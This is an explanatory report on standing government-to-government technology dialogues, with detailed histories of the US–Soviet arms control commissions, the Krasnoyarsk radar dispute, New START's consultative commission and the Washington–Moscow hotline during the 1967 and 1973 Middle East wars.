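# Standing technology dialogues between governments: their record, their limits and their handling of secrecy

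## What a standing technology dialogue is and how to judge one

A standing technology dialogue is a channel through which two governments meet repeatedly, under a fixed mandate, about a technology that both consider dangerous or sensitive. It differs from a single negotiation, which ends when the parties sign an agreement or give up. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the best-known early dialogues in the 1960s and 1970s, on nuclear weapons and on warships. Governments have since held them on reactor safety, scientific exchange, computer intrusions and artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general), as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

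Much of the work in these dialogues consists of confidence-building measures, a Cold War term for agreed practices that make a state's conduct easier to interpret without limiting its forces. Advance notice of a missile test is a typical example. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and a Berkeley laboratory, defines them as "measures that address, prevent, or resolve uncertainties among states".

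### Types of channel

A standing commission is a permanent body with named representatives and a duty to keep meeting. The United States and the Soviet Union created one in December 1972, the Standing Consultative Commission, to look after their new agreements on missiles and missile defences. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* (1972), each government appointed a commissioner and a deputy. The commissioners had to meet at least twice a year, normally in Geneva, and either could call an extra session on reasonable notice. The commission closed its 55th session in August 1997, according to the public statement reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *ABM Treaty Demarcation Agreement* (1997), so it had averaged slightly more than two sessions a year. Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had been attending in place of the dissolved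 Soviet Union since 1993.

A working group is a body of officials or experts below ministerial level that does the detailed work. In 1971 a special working group from the American and Soviet delegations to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) negotiated an update to the Washington–Moscow hotline. The US Secretary of State and the Soviet Foreign Minister then signed the agreement. The introduction to the *Agreement Between the United States of America* (1984), by which the two governments expanded the hotline again, describes both steps. SALT was a negotiation, not a standing dialogue, but in both, specialists settle the technical terms and ministers commit their governments to them.

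In an annual review, the two sides meet once a year to discuss how an agreement is working. The American and Soviet navies began doing this under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 (IncSea), which set rules to keep their ships and aircraft from endangering each other on and over the high seas. One agreement can include several types of channel. Under IncSea, the navies also generally give three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft, and they pass information about incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

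A crisis line is a dedicated link for urgent messages. The most famous, the original "hotline", dates from the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America* (1963), in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link "for use in time of emergency". Each government promised to keep the link working continuously and to deliver any message promptly to its own leader. The equipment was telegraphic, with page printers at both ends, so the link could not carry speech. According to a policy statement in FAS's *Hotline*, American officials thought the two sides should generally reserve it for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation.

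A notification system carries messages in an agreed format, many of them routine. The State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center handles the American end, with watch officers on duty around the clock. As of 2020 they handled notifications in six languages and exchanged them with Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan, the members of the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe and two international secretariats, according to the State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*. By late 2024 the office had become the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. It then dealt with subjects ranging from missile launches and chemical weapons destruction to international cyber incidents, according to Gamberini's *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC)* (2024).

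### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats also sort talks by who takes part. The United States Institute of Peace's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy* defines Track 1 as official business between governments, Track 1.5 as talks that officials attend in an unofficial capacity alongside experts from outside government, and Track 2 as talks without officials. One Track 2 example is the dialogue on AI in national security between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Their experts met in neutral countries over about five years, with money from two private foundations, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

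People use unofficial formats because they can talk more freely there. Jennifer Staats, a USIP expert, argues that officials in a Track 1.5 meeting can go beyond their talking points and float a "trial balloon" without fear that their comments will become public. She adds that the channel can stay open when official talks break down. Unofficial talks sometimes become official, as did those behind the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which started on Track 2 and finished on Track 1.

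But private experts cannot commit a government. They cannot change how a navy's pilots approach a foreign bomber or order a duty officer to send a warning. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* argues that Track 2 talks on AI are valuable and should continue, but that "there is no substitute for direct government-to-government engagement", even if it starts modestly. The nine cases that follow are all Track 1 channels.

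### Confidentiality and assurance

Officials on Track 1 want privacy for the same reasons as anyone on Track 1.5, and they have more to lose. A negotiator who hints at a concession and then sees it reported in the newspapers must defend it at home before getting anything in return, so it is safer to hint at nothing. Bargaining theorists have formalized this argument. A naval officer who admits that one of his pilots flew recklessly needs to know that the admission will stay within the delegations. But many of these dialogues exist to reassure people, and a private dialogue gives outsiders little reassurance because they can't easily tell a frank exchange about a near-collision from an exchange of pleasantries.

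Mutual transparency is disclosure between the two governments, which may stay hidden from everyone else. Public transparency is disclosure to legislatures, other states, researchers, the press and citizens. The notifications described above are almost entirely mutual. They include notices of inspections, data on strategic weapons and advance word of major exercises. The U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* describes such exchanges as "a key element in building strategic stability".

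A channel can have a good deal of mutual transparency with almost no public transparency. In May 2021 the American and Russian navies met in Moscow for their annual IncSea review and went over a year of intercepts between their aircraft and encounters between their ships, presumably case by case. The public got only a few short paragraphs, in the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). The notice gives the date, the place, the general subject and some history of the agreement, but it omits the number of incidents, any complaints by either side, and whether anyone agreed to do anything differently.

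Several audiences have a stake in what comes out of a dialogue, and they want different things. The other government wants to know what its rival can do and what it intends. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued for the AI talks with China because the meetings would give Washington an insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That also gives the Chinese side a reason to be careful about what it brings.

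At home, a delegation answers to the agencies that must carry out what it agrees and to the legislature that controls the money. Allies and other states worry about deals made at their expense. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* that allies may welcome calmer relations between the two powers but still fear that they are settling technology controls or the future of Taiwan without them. In Liu's account, allies fear being briefed afterwards instead of consulted beforehand. The public, including researchers and the press, usually comes last and has to work from official summaries.

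### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to each of the nine cases.

1. What was the channel mandated to do? A crisis line that delivers its messages has done its job even if the crisis ends badly. Nor is it a fair complaint against IncSea that both navies kept their fleets, because the agreement is a confidence-building measure and put no ceiling on ships. Vague mandates are harder to deal with. The White House described the US–China Board of Investment, a product of the May 2026 summit, only as a forum for investment-related issues, as Liu points out. Almost any meeting would satisfy a mandate like that.

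2. What did it deliver that an outsider can check? A signed text counts, as does a changed rule or a record of messages sent. The first meeting of the IncSea consultative committee led to a protocol, signed in May 1973, in which each side pledged not to make simulated attacks on the other's nonmilitary ships, according to FAS. Compare the first AI talks under the US–China trade mechanism in September 2026. In the account in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese spokesman confirmed that the talks had taken place and gave nothing of their content.

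3. Did it work in a real crisis? This means asking whether anyone used the channel, whether the other side answered, and whether the answer changed what either of them did next. Years of punctual meetings are weak evidence here, since quiet years do not test a channel meant for emergencies.

4. What interrupted or ended it? The cause matters as much as the gap. The two navies skipped their 2020 review because of the COVID-19 pandemic, which has no bearing on how much they valued it. Their reviews have had other breaks, some of several years, and have resumed each time, as the U.S. Naval Institute noted after the 2017 meeting. A government that suspends a channel in protest is doing something else again. Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren argue from past US–China experience that such dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending (Godek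 and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, go on to propose a new one on that pattern).

5. What did the two sides disclose, and to whom? Much depends on the kind of document. A joint statement is a public text whose wording both sides have agreed. A readout is one government's own summary, usually written without the other's approval, and two readouts of the same meeting can differ a great deal. After the May 2026 summit both governments used the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In the Chinese readout Xi Jinping called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries, while the White House fact sheet left Taiwan out altogether, as Liu found when she compared them. Readouts are therefore better evidence of what each government wants its audience to hear than of what happened in the room.

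### Why success is hard to measure

Even good answers to these questions leave it uncertain whether a dialogue made anyone safer, mainly because the accidents it prevents leave no record. Nobody can observe how many collisions there would have been in 1975 without the agreement.

Often the remaining evidence is the word of people who were involved. In 1983 John Lehman, then US Secretary of the Navy, told a news conference that IncSea had "worked very well". When some form of Soviet harassment became a pattern, he said, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped". He added that, after Soviet complaints, the Americans had changed how their aircraft joined up on Soviet bombers. The naval historian David Winkler quotes these remarks in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022). Lehman's testimony is useful, especially because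 he admitted that his own side had needed correcting, but he ran one of the two navies and offered no figures.

Incident counts might not settle the matter anyway. In the spring of 1980 the US Navy sent a single ship, the USS *Harlan County*, to watch Soviet antisubmarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The United States counted six Soviet violations of the agreement between 11 and 18 April, and two more incidents followed before the end of the month. This American count could equally reflect worse Soviet conduct or where one American ship happened to be. Fewer incidents in another year might mean better conduct, fewer ships at sea, or officers who had stopped reporting them.

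The records that could help determine which of these readings is right tend to stay classified for a long time. Outsiders studying recent years rely on short official notices and what participants choose to disclose. More material is available on the Cold War, though it comes mainly from the American side.

It is also hard to tell whether a dialogue reduces dangerous encounters at sea. Governments on good terms hold more meetings and have fewer such encounters, so better relations may explain both. Researchers at Princeton University expected Track 2 talks to be less useful in conflicts where the parties see no interest in negotiating and outside powers have a stake in the fighting. If the same is true of official talks, dialogues will look most effective where they were least needed.

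Bad years are therefore the most informative, and 1980 was one. Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan the previous December, the *Harlan County* incidents had just occurred, and the annual naval review was due in Moscow on 12 May. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review, and a senior admiral asked the Pentagon to approve a ninety-day delay in case he decided to. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against postponement because the Soviets might claim that the Americans had breached the accord and demand to renegotiate it, and because the review was the place to seek redress for violations. Cifrino's view prevailed, according to Winkler, and two weeks later an American delegation was in Moscow to discuss the incidents.

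The Americans showed their displeasure by declining the lavish social programme outside the capital. The Soviet delegation had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but when it came to Washington in 1981, its outing included a home and garden store in the Virginia suburbs. The talks themselves stayed cordial, and Winkler writes that the Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The meetings probably continued because both navies had ships and crews to protect, whatever their governments thought of each other. Godek and Elmgren's conditions would suggest this narrow explanation, and a warm political climate cannot explain meetings held in those years.

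## The US–Soviet and US–Russian arms control commissions

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements concluding the first round of SALT. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, since a country with a nationwide shield might believe it could strike first and survive retaliation. An Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for offensive missiles. Each government used its own satellites and other sensors, known as "national technical means", to monitor the other, and promised not to interfere with the other's sensors. Neither agreement allowed inspectors on the other side's territory.

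The SALT I negotiators created the Standing Consultative Commission so that the United States and the Soviet Union could ask each other about activities that satellite photographs left unclear. A photograph can show new construction, for example, without showing what it is for. The best account of the commission's early years is the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the record of a secret hearing that the committee published six weeks later with the sensitive passages removed. The two witnesses were the serving American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, and his predecessor, Sidney Graybeal.

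### Mandate and method

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty gave the commission seven tasks. The most important was to consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The two sides would also use the commission to volunteer information to build confidence, discuss unintended interference with satellites, and agree on how to dismantle surplus defences. The other three tasks were to consider changes in the strategic situation, amendments to the treaty and further limits on arms. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) points out that the commission could not impose sanctions. It also could not rule against either side, because each had one commissioner and neither could outvote the other.

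Each commissioner brought a deputy, two executive secretaries and as many advisers as his government wanted. Graybeal had spent fourteen years at the CIA working on foreign missiles and space activities, and the American deputies in the 1970s were all generals or admirals. A senior intelligence officer sat with the American delegation to make sure it did not reveal how Washington got its information. The commissioners held two sessions a year in Geneva, where meetings generally alternated between the Soviet mission and an annex of the American one. Between sessions they could send each other written or oral messages.

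The commission's regulations, signed on 30 May 1973, have nine short paragraphs. The eighth provides that proceedings "shall be conducted in private" and bars the commission from publishing them "except with the express consent of both Commissioners", so either side could keep the record closed. The press generally got an agreed announcement when a session opened and closed, plus the date and place of each meeting. The rule bound the commission but not the governments. Graybeal told the senators that the negotiating record made clear that no commissioner could veto a US government decision to publish.

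A compliance question usually began when American intelligence agencies noticed something odd, such as a new kind of missile silo. Intelligence officials compared the evidence with the agreements, an interagency working group under the National Security Council set out the options, and the president decided whether to raise the matter in Geneva. Buchheim thought the government should not raise questions that would expose an intelligence source, that were trivial, or that would take more intelligence effort than they were worth. A question also had to relate to the terms of an existing agreement.

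The American commissioner then put the question to his Soviet counterpart, with advance notice where possible. Graybeal believed that the Soviet replies came from the Politburo and Leonid Brezhnev. An exchange could end with an explanation, a change in conduct or a signed text in English and Russian. The administration reported any specific understandings to six congressional committees but did not give them the minutes of the working group that prepared the choice of questions.

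### What the commission settled in the 1970s

According to Buchheim, compliance disputes took up only a small fraction of the commission's time. The commission spent most of its time carrying out the agreements, and its main products were two sets of dismantling procedures that Henry Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, signed on 3 July 1974. The 1972 agreements required some old launchers to be dismantled but did not define dismantling. The commission decided that returning a dismantled launcher to service should take longer than building a new one. The Americans proposed a rigorous list of steps to guarantee this and, by Graybeal's estimate, got about 80 percent of it. The procedures were kept secret at Soviet request and were still secret in 1979.

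The Soviets soon violated the procedures. When a new Soviet missile submarine left port for sea trials, they had to start dismantling older land-based launchers to compensate and finish within four months. By early 1976 they were late on 41 launchers. The Americans were about to complain when the Soviets admitted the delay and promised to finish by 1 June. The Soviets also accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement missiles begin sea trials before then. According to a State Department report printed with the hearing, they met both conditions.

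In September 1979 the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson gave a different account, writing that the Soviets had lied about finishing in June and that the work had dragged on until October. Graybeal said only that they "did eventually get back on schedule". He called the delay a clear violation of the procedures, the only one he knew of, but he did not believe the Soviets had ever had more working launchers than the agreement allowed. Readers of Anderson's column had little chance of judging between these accounts because the procedures were secret.

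In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence saw signs that the radar of a Soviet air defence system, the SA-5, was tracking ballistic missiles in flight. The treaty prohibited testing air defence equipment "in an ABM mode", since otherwise a country could turn its defences against aircraft into a defence against missiles. But the Soviets may have been using the radar only to take measurements during their own missile tests, and the Americans had said in 1972 that they would not object to radars used for that purpose. When the Americans raised the matter, the Soviets denied any prohibited test, and the activity stopped a short time later without the Soviets having to admit any wrongdoing.

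The United States also changed its conduct. From 1973 it placed prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet over some of its Minuteman missile silos during modernization work. The Soviets complained that the shelters hid the silos from their satellites. The Americans insisted that the shelters were only there to keep the weather out, but cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979. Graybeal considered this the one legitimate Soviet complaint. He thought the Soviets had raised another, about 177 obsolete American launchers, partly to balance the number of American complaints. Buchheim agreed that the Soviets insisted on roughly equal numbers of questions from each side.

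The commission did worse where the negotiators had left terms undefined. In 1972 the Americans failed to get an agreed definition of a "heavy" missile, so they issued their own. The Soviets then deployed the SS-19, which was heavy by the American definition but broke no agreed rule. The commission discussed the issue in 1975 and then left it to the SALT II negotiators, who wrote a definition into the new treaty.

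Buchheim concluded that in every case the United States had raised, either the Soviets had stopped the activity or new information had removed the concern. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, a copy of the ABM Treaty with a short history, repeats this almost word for word. His conclusion carries some weight because it is an American judgement in the Soviets' favour, but the SS-19 fits it badly. Buchheim also had an interest in defending the commission while the Senate was considering SALT II.

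### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 an American spy satellite detected a huge new radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Analysts concluded that it had been under construction for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*.

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. A radar deep inside the country could also help guide interceptors. Such radars take years to build, so a government that already had them could put together a nationwide defence much faster. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest Soviet border and faced northeast across some 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory, according to the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, the declassified instructions for the American delegation to a treaty review in 1988.

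The Soviets said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The Americans replied that its angle was suited to watching the horizon for missiles, that satellites would seldom pass through its field of view, and that other Soviet radars could do the job better. The radar also filled a major gap in the Soviet warning network.

American officials pressed the Soviets about the Siberian radar for years in several forums, up to the level of the president and the Soviet general secretary, but the public learned little about the commission's part in this. In December 1986 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the Americans had raised the radar in the commission. Baroness Young, answering for the British government, said that the commission's proceedings were confidential, but that the Americans had raised the radar on various occasions without getting a satisfactory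 reply (Hansard, 1986). Citing a secret report, Gertz had already written in the Washington Times that American officials had used the commission to ask for a halt to construction (*Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, 1985).

The National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* contains a Soviet memorandum of 21 November 1987 that gives a rare view of the Soviet side. Its six signatories, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted nothing and pointed to a new American radar at Thule in Greenland and another under construction at Fylingdales in Britain, which the Americans described as upgrades of older ones. They suggested that both sides mothball the disputed radars and drop their complaints. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised not to leave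 the ABM Treaty for ten years. They would leave the other American accusations to the commission, but they treated Krasnoyarsk as a matter for the leaders.

The Soviets publicly made a version of that last offer in July 1988, asking for nine or ten more years of the treaty, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported. Viktor Karpov, the official who announced it, had been the first Soviet deputy commissioner. The condition would have restricted the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. Reagan's advisers were divided that month over whether to declare the radar a "material breach", which would have given him legal grounds for leaving the treaty. His national security adviser, Powell, reported this division to him in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)* before a meeting on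 the question.

By then the Americans were making less use of the commission themselves. Under its instructions for the August 1988 review, the US delegation was to document the US position but "refrain from entering into negotiations" on the open issues. The delegates had to read out prepared statements as written and finish within a week. They could accept a joint statement only if the Soviets agreed to demolish the radar. They also had to tell the Soviets that the review made the commission's second session that year unnecessary.

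The review ended on 31 August with separate statements. In theirs, the Americans accused the Soviets of linking any correction to "unacceptable demands", according to a copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists (1988). In it they also declared new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" until the radar came down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. But William Burns, the head of the American delegation, planned to tell Karpov privately that Washington would study a new Soviet idea, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the review.

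That October the Soviets halted construction and offered to turn the station into a space research centre. An ambassador told the Los Angeles Times, in *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, that the dispute had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to get an admission and the Soviets just as determined not to make one.

In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev gave way and promised President Bush in a letter to dismantle the station unconditionally. On 23 October Shevardnadze, who had signed the 1987 memorandum, said publicly that a station "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids" had been "an open violation" of the treaty, as translated in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. American officials did not see signs of dismantling until the following May. According to the Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990), the Soviets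 were trying to clear the way for a treaty on strategic arms.

The SA-5 dispute had been much easier to settle, because the Soviets could stop testing and say nothing. They could not resolve the Krasnoyarsk dispute as quietly, because satellite images would show whether the building was still standing, and demolishing it would look like a confession. Only the Soviet leadership could decide to accept that, and it did so when it wanted a new treaty and had begun to admit past mistakes. A better-run commission might have produced a compromise sooner, but it is hard to see how two commissioners could have persuaded Moscow to admit a violation.

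### Did privacy solve problems or hide them?

Buchheim said the privacy rule had made exchanges candid but conflicted with the American preference for openness. The Soviets, he said, would tolerate almost any language in a confidential setting, including the word "cheating", but "they do not take well to it out in the street". Graybeal added that privacy let the two sides clear up an ambiguous activity before outsiders decided that it was a violation and that the agreements were collapsing. He also wanted to keep Moscow uncertain about what American intelligence could detect. But he thought privacy mattered most while a question was open, and that the government should reconsider whether to publish the results.

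The Soviets wanted more secrecy than that. They complained about press articles that appeared before a special session on compliance in early 1975. In March 1978 they objected again because the US government had published a paper on compliance the month before. The Americans answered that they had to keep the public informed.

At the 1979 hearing, Senator Edmund Muskie observed that the public heard specific accusations of Soviet cheating but only general assurances in reply, and that people tend to believe the specific charge. Senator John Glenn worried that an administration that had put so much effort into selling SALT II would be slow to report violations of it. Graybeal replied that a treaty's supporters had the most reason to raise doubts early, before they grew. That is a fair account of their incentives, but Glenn was worried about the questions an administration chose not to raise,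 and Congress did not see the minutes of the meetings that dealt with such questions.

Critics outside government wanted Soviet violations made public. Soon after the discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar, Hamm's *Soviet SALT Cheating*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, urged the administration to "document and publicize" them and to leave the ABM Treaty unless Moscow could refute the evidence.

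Reagan stayed in the treaty but publicized alleged Soviet violations. In January 1984 he sent Congress a report it had requested on Soviet non-compliance, which analysed seven issues (covering message, Reagan Library 1984). *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements*, by Reagan, lists further reports in February and December 1985 and March 1987. In his February 1985 message, he wrote that the Soviets had not satisfactorily explained the issues in the first report (Reagan Library 1985). Everard argues in an academic thesis, *Arms Control Discourse*, that the commission suffered in these years because the administration played it down throughout Reagan's first term and public accusations of cheating made useful talks there even harder.

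The public charges varied in quality. An outside advisory committee produced a longer list, which Reagan held for ten months and then sent to Congress in October 1984 without endorsing it. The Arms Control Association, which supported the treaty, called the committee's findings "largely stale claims", according to Time's *A report on arms infractions*. One finding concerned Soviet aircraft carriers in the Turkish straits and a 1936 convention that the United States had never signed.

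The Krasnoyarsk charge was much stronger, and the treaty's supporters accepted it. In *Radar Violation*, Keeny, the association's president, insisted that he and other prominent defenders of the treaty had consistently called the radar a violation. They could judge this because the treaty was public and everyone knew where the radar was. Outsiders had neither the rules nor the evidence to judge the launchers of 1976.

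The Krasnoyarsk case does not show whether privacy or public accusation works better. A satellite found the radar and the New York Post carried a column about it on 27 July 1983, so privacy did not keep it hidden. Public accusation did not bring it down quickly, although it probably made it harder for Reagan to sign a new treaty while the radar stood. The successes of the 1970s suggest that privacy helps when a government can change course without admitting anything. But they concerned smaller matters and came when relations were better, so privacy may explain only part of them.

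The commission continued to meet after the dispute ended. At the 1997 session mentioned earlier, the delegations finished negotiating the line between permitted defences and ABM systems, known as "demarcation" (their statement is in Disarmament Diplomacy). The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002 (Nuclear Threat Initiative), and the commission lost its main purpose.

### New START and its Bilateral Consultative Commission

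The last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic weapons was New START, which took effect in February 2011 and capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Its standing body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, was supposed to meet at least twice a year. This commission had much better information than its predecessor. Each country could inspect the other's territory up to eighteen times a year, and the two exchanged data every six months. They also notified each other of changes through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. By early 2023 the State Department had counted 328 inspections and more than 25,000 notifications.

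New START's publication rules also distinguished more kinds of information than the old privacy rule had. Under Article VII, each government could publish data about its own forces, and either could publish the overall totals for both sides. They needed agreement in the commission to release other information obtained through the treaty. Site diagrams, geographic coordinates and the identifying numbers of individual missiles were to stay secret unless the commission decided otherwise. The public could therefore check the totals against the treaty's limits without seeing details that might help an attacker.

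None of this kept the commission going once relations collapsed. The two sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia formally barred American inspectors, complaining that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working on equal terms. The commission had last met in October 2021 and was due to discuss the halted inspections in Cairo on 29 November 2022. Russia called off the meeting the day before, and its officials blamed American policy, including support for Ukraine.

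In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. Russia said it would still respect the treaty's numerical limits and keep notifying the United States of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. It stopped the inspections, data exchanges and other notifications that would have let the United States verify the limits, and the United States withheld its own data in return. That May the United States published its own totals anyway, as Article VII allowed.

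The commission was meant to resolve disputes of this kind, but it could not resolve this one because Russia would not attend in 2022. By contrast, the American navy had gone to its annual meeting with the Soviets in 1980 despite the invasion of Afghanistan.

### After New START

New START expired in February 2026. No treaty had replaced it when the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and President Trump was calling for "a new, improved and modernized" one that included China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China has less reason to accept limits because it has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000.

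The Shenzhen meeting, the first between the three leaders, produced a one-page joint declaration. Only the last of its four points concerns nuclear weapons. In that point, the leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), gives no date for this dialogue and names no officials to run it. It contains no limits on weapons and no provision for inspections or data exchanges.

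Putin called the three-way format "useful and substantive". Daryl Kimball, the current head of the Arms Control Association, said the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks. The promised dialogue still has no mandate, named representatives, minimum number of meetings or rules about what its members may disclose. The two governments had given the Standing Consultative Commission all of these by the end of May 1973, about a year after they signed the ABM Treaty.

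## Hotlines and Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and their use for cyber incidents

Unlike an arms control commission, a message line can work without two delegations agreeing to meet. It needs only working equipment and somebody on duty at each end. Washington and Moscow have kept at least one such line open since 1963, through every break in their formal talks.

### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev had to bargain through ordinary diplomatic channels and improvised substitutes. Official messages typically took six hours to arrive, according to *High-Stakes Hotline* in the local American newspaper 27east. Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word message in which Khrushchev proposed a settlement. Before the Americans had drafted a reply, a tougher message arrived demanding that the United States remove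 its missiles from Turkey. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020) describes how Kennedy's advisers had to guess at Soviet intentions from the two contradictory messages.

The idea of a direct link predated the Cuban missile crisis. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, suggested one to American officials in 1958. According to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017), both governments showed interest, but the talks stalled until the crisis. The United States made a formal proposal in December 1962, the Soviets accepted it in April 1963, and the link went into service on 30 August.

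Early proposals for the Washington-Moscow hotline were for a telephone, but planners chose text because they feared that a call between leaders would encourage hasty decisions, outbursts of temper, clumsy phrasing and mistranslation. A written message gave the recipient time to translate it, consult advisers and think. The main cable ran about 10,000 miles from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013). The Americans sent four teletype machines to Moscow and received four made in East Germany. Operators have tested the link every hour since it opened, according to History.com's *In Case of Emergency the Washington Moscow Hotline Turns 50*.

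### The wars of 1967 and 1973

American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Six-Day War of June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria, and the United States backed Israel. Premier Kosygin and President Johnson exchanged nineteen messages between 5 and 10 June, and the Soviets began every exchange but one.

Neither side used the line during the three weeks of rising tension before the war, when it might have done the most good. Kosygin's first message, on 5 June, could have gone through an embassy a few hours later. Simon and Simon suspect that the Soviets drafted it before the fighting started and sent it to buy time for their allies. The evidence is that Kosygin had inspected the machine beforehand, and that the message mentioned only Egypt and Israel although Syria and Jordan were already fighting. This evidence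 is circumstantial, and the two historians doubt that Russian archives will ever settle what the Soviets intended.

The next day, messages on the hotline moved faster than instructions to the diplomats. Johnson's reply to a second message reached Moscow at 6:43 p.m., when the American and Soviet ambassadors to the United Nations had already been meeting in New York for 45 minutes. The American ambassador had to tell his Soviet colleague what Johnson had written. A Soviet deputy foreign minister then telephoned New York on an open line, ignoring security rules, to say that new instructions were coming.

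In the same reply, Johnson complained about Soviet press reports that American aircraft had joined the attack on Egypt and told Kosygin, "you know where our carriers are". This had a more useful effect. The Soviets checked with their own ships in the Mediterranean, which confirmed the American account, and the charge disappeared from the Soviet press. But Kosygin never told Johnson about the check, so the Americans kept rebutting an accusation that Moscow had dropped.

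On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin what had happened and that the American forces heading for the scene were only going to investigate. Kosygin, who had not heard of the attack, passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. The planners of 1963 had intended the hotline for situations much like this, in which one side needed to explain quickly a military movement that the other might misread.

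Two days later Kosygin used the line to threaten that the Soviet Union would take necessary actions, "including military", unless Israel stopped fighting within hours. The two leaders exchanged six messages in little more than three hours. Johnson's were calm and said that Israel was about to stop, but he also ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The crisis passed that day, partly because Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights. Johnson later told Kosygin that their exchanges had helped. They probably did on 8 June, but on 10 June the leaders used the line for a threat as well as for reassurance.

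At first the Johnson administration refused to say whether it had used the hotline. After the Soviets revealed on 8 June 1967 that the leaders were in contact, the administration confirmed the contact but would not discuss the messages. The United States has since declassified them. Simon and Simon count eleven known occasions when either side used the line during the Cold War. In 2017 they found only the 1967 correspondence readily accessible.

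In the next Arab–Israeli war, in October 1973, Soviet and American leaders chose between the hotline and the Soviet ambassador in Washington. On 23 October Leonid Brezhnev used the hotline to protest that Israel was breaking a ceasefire, and President Nixon answered on it. The following evening Brezhnev sent a much graver message through the ambassador instead, warning that the Soviet Union might have to act alone. The Americans replied through the ambassador too. Overnight they put their forces on DEFCON 3, a heightened level of alert, and expected Moscow to notice.

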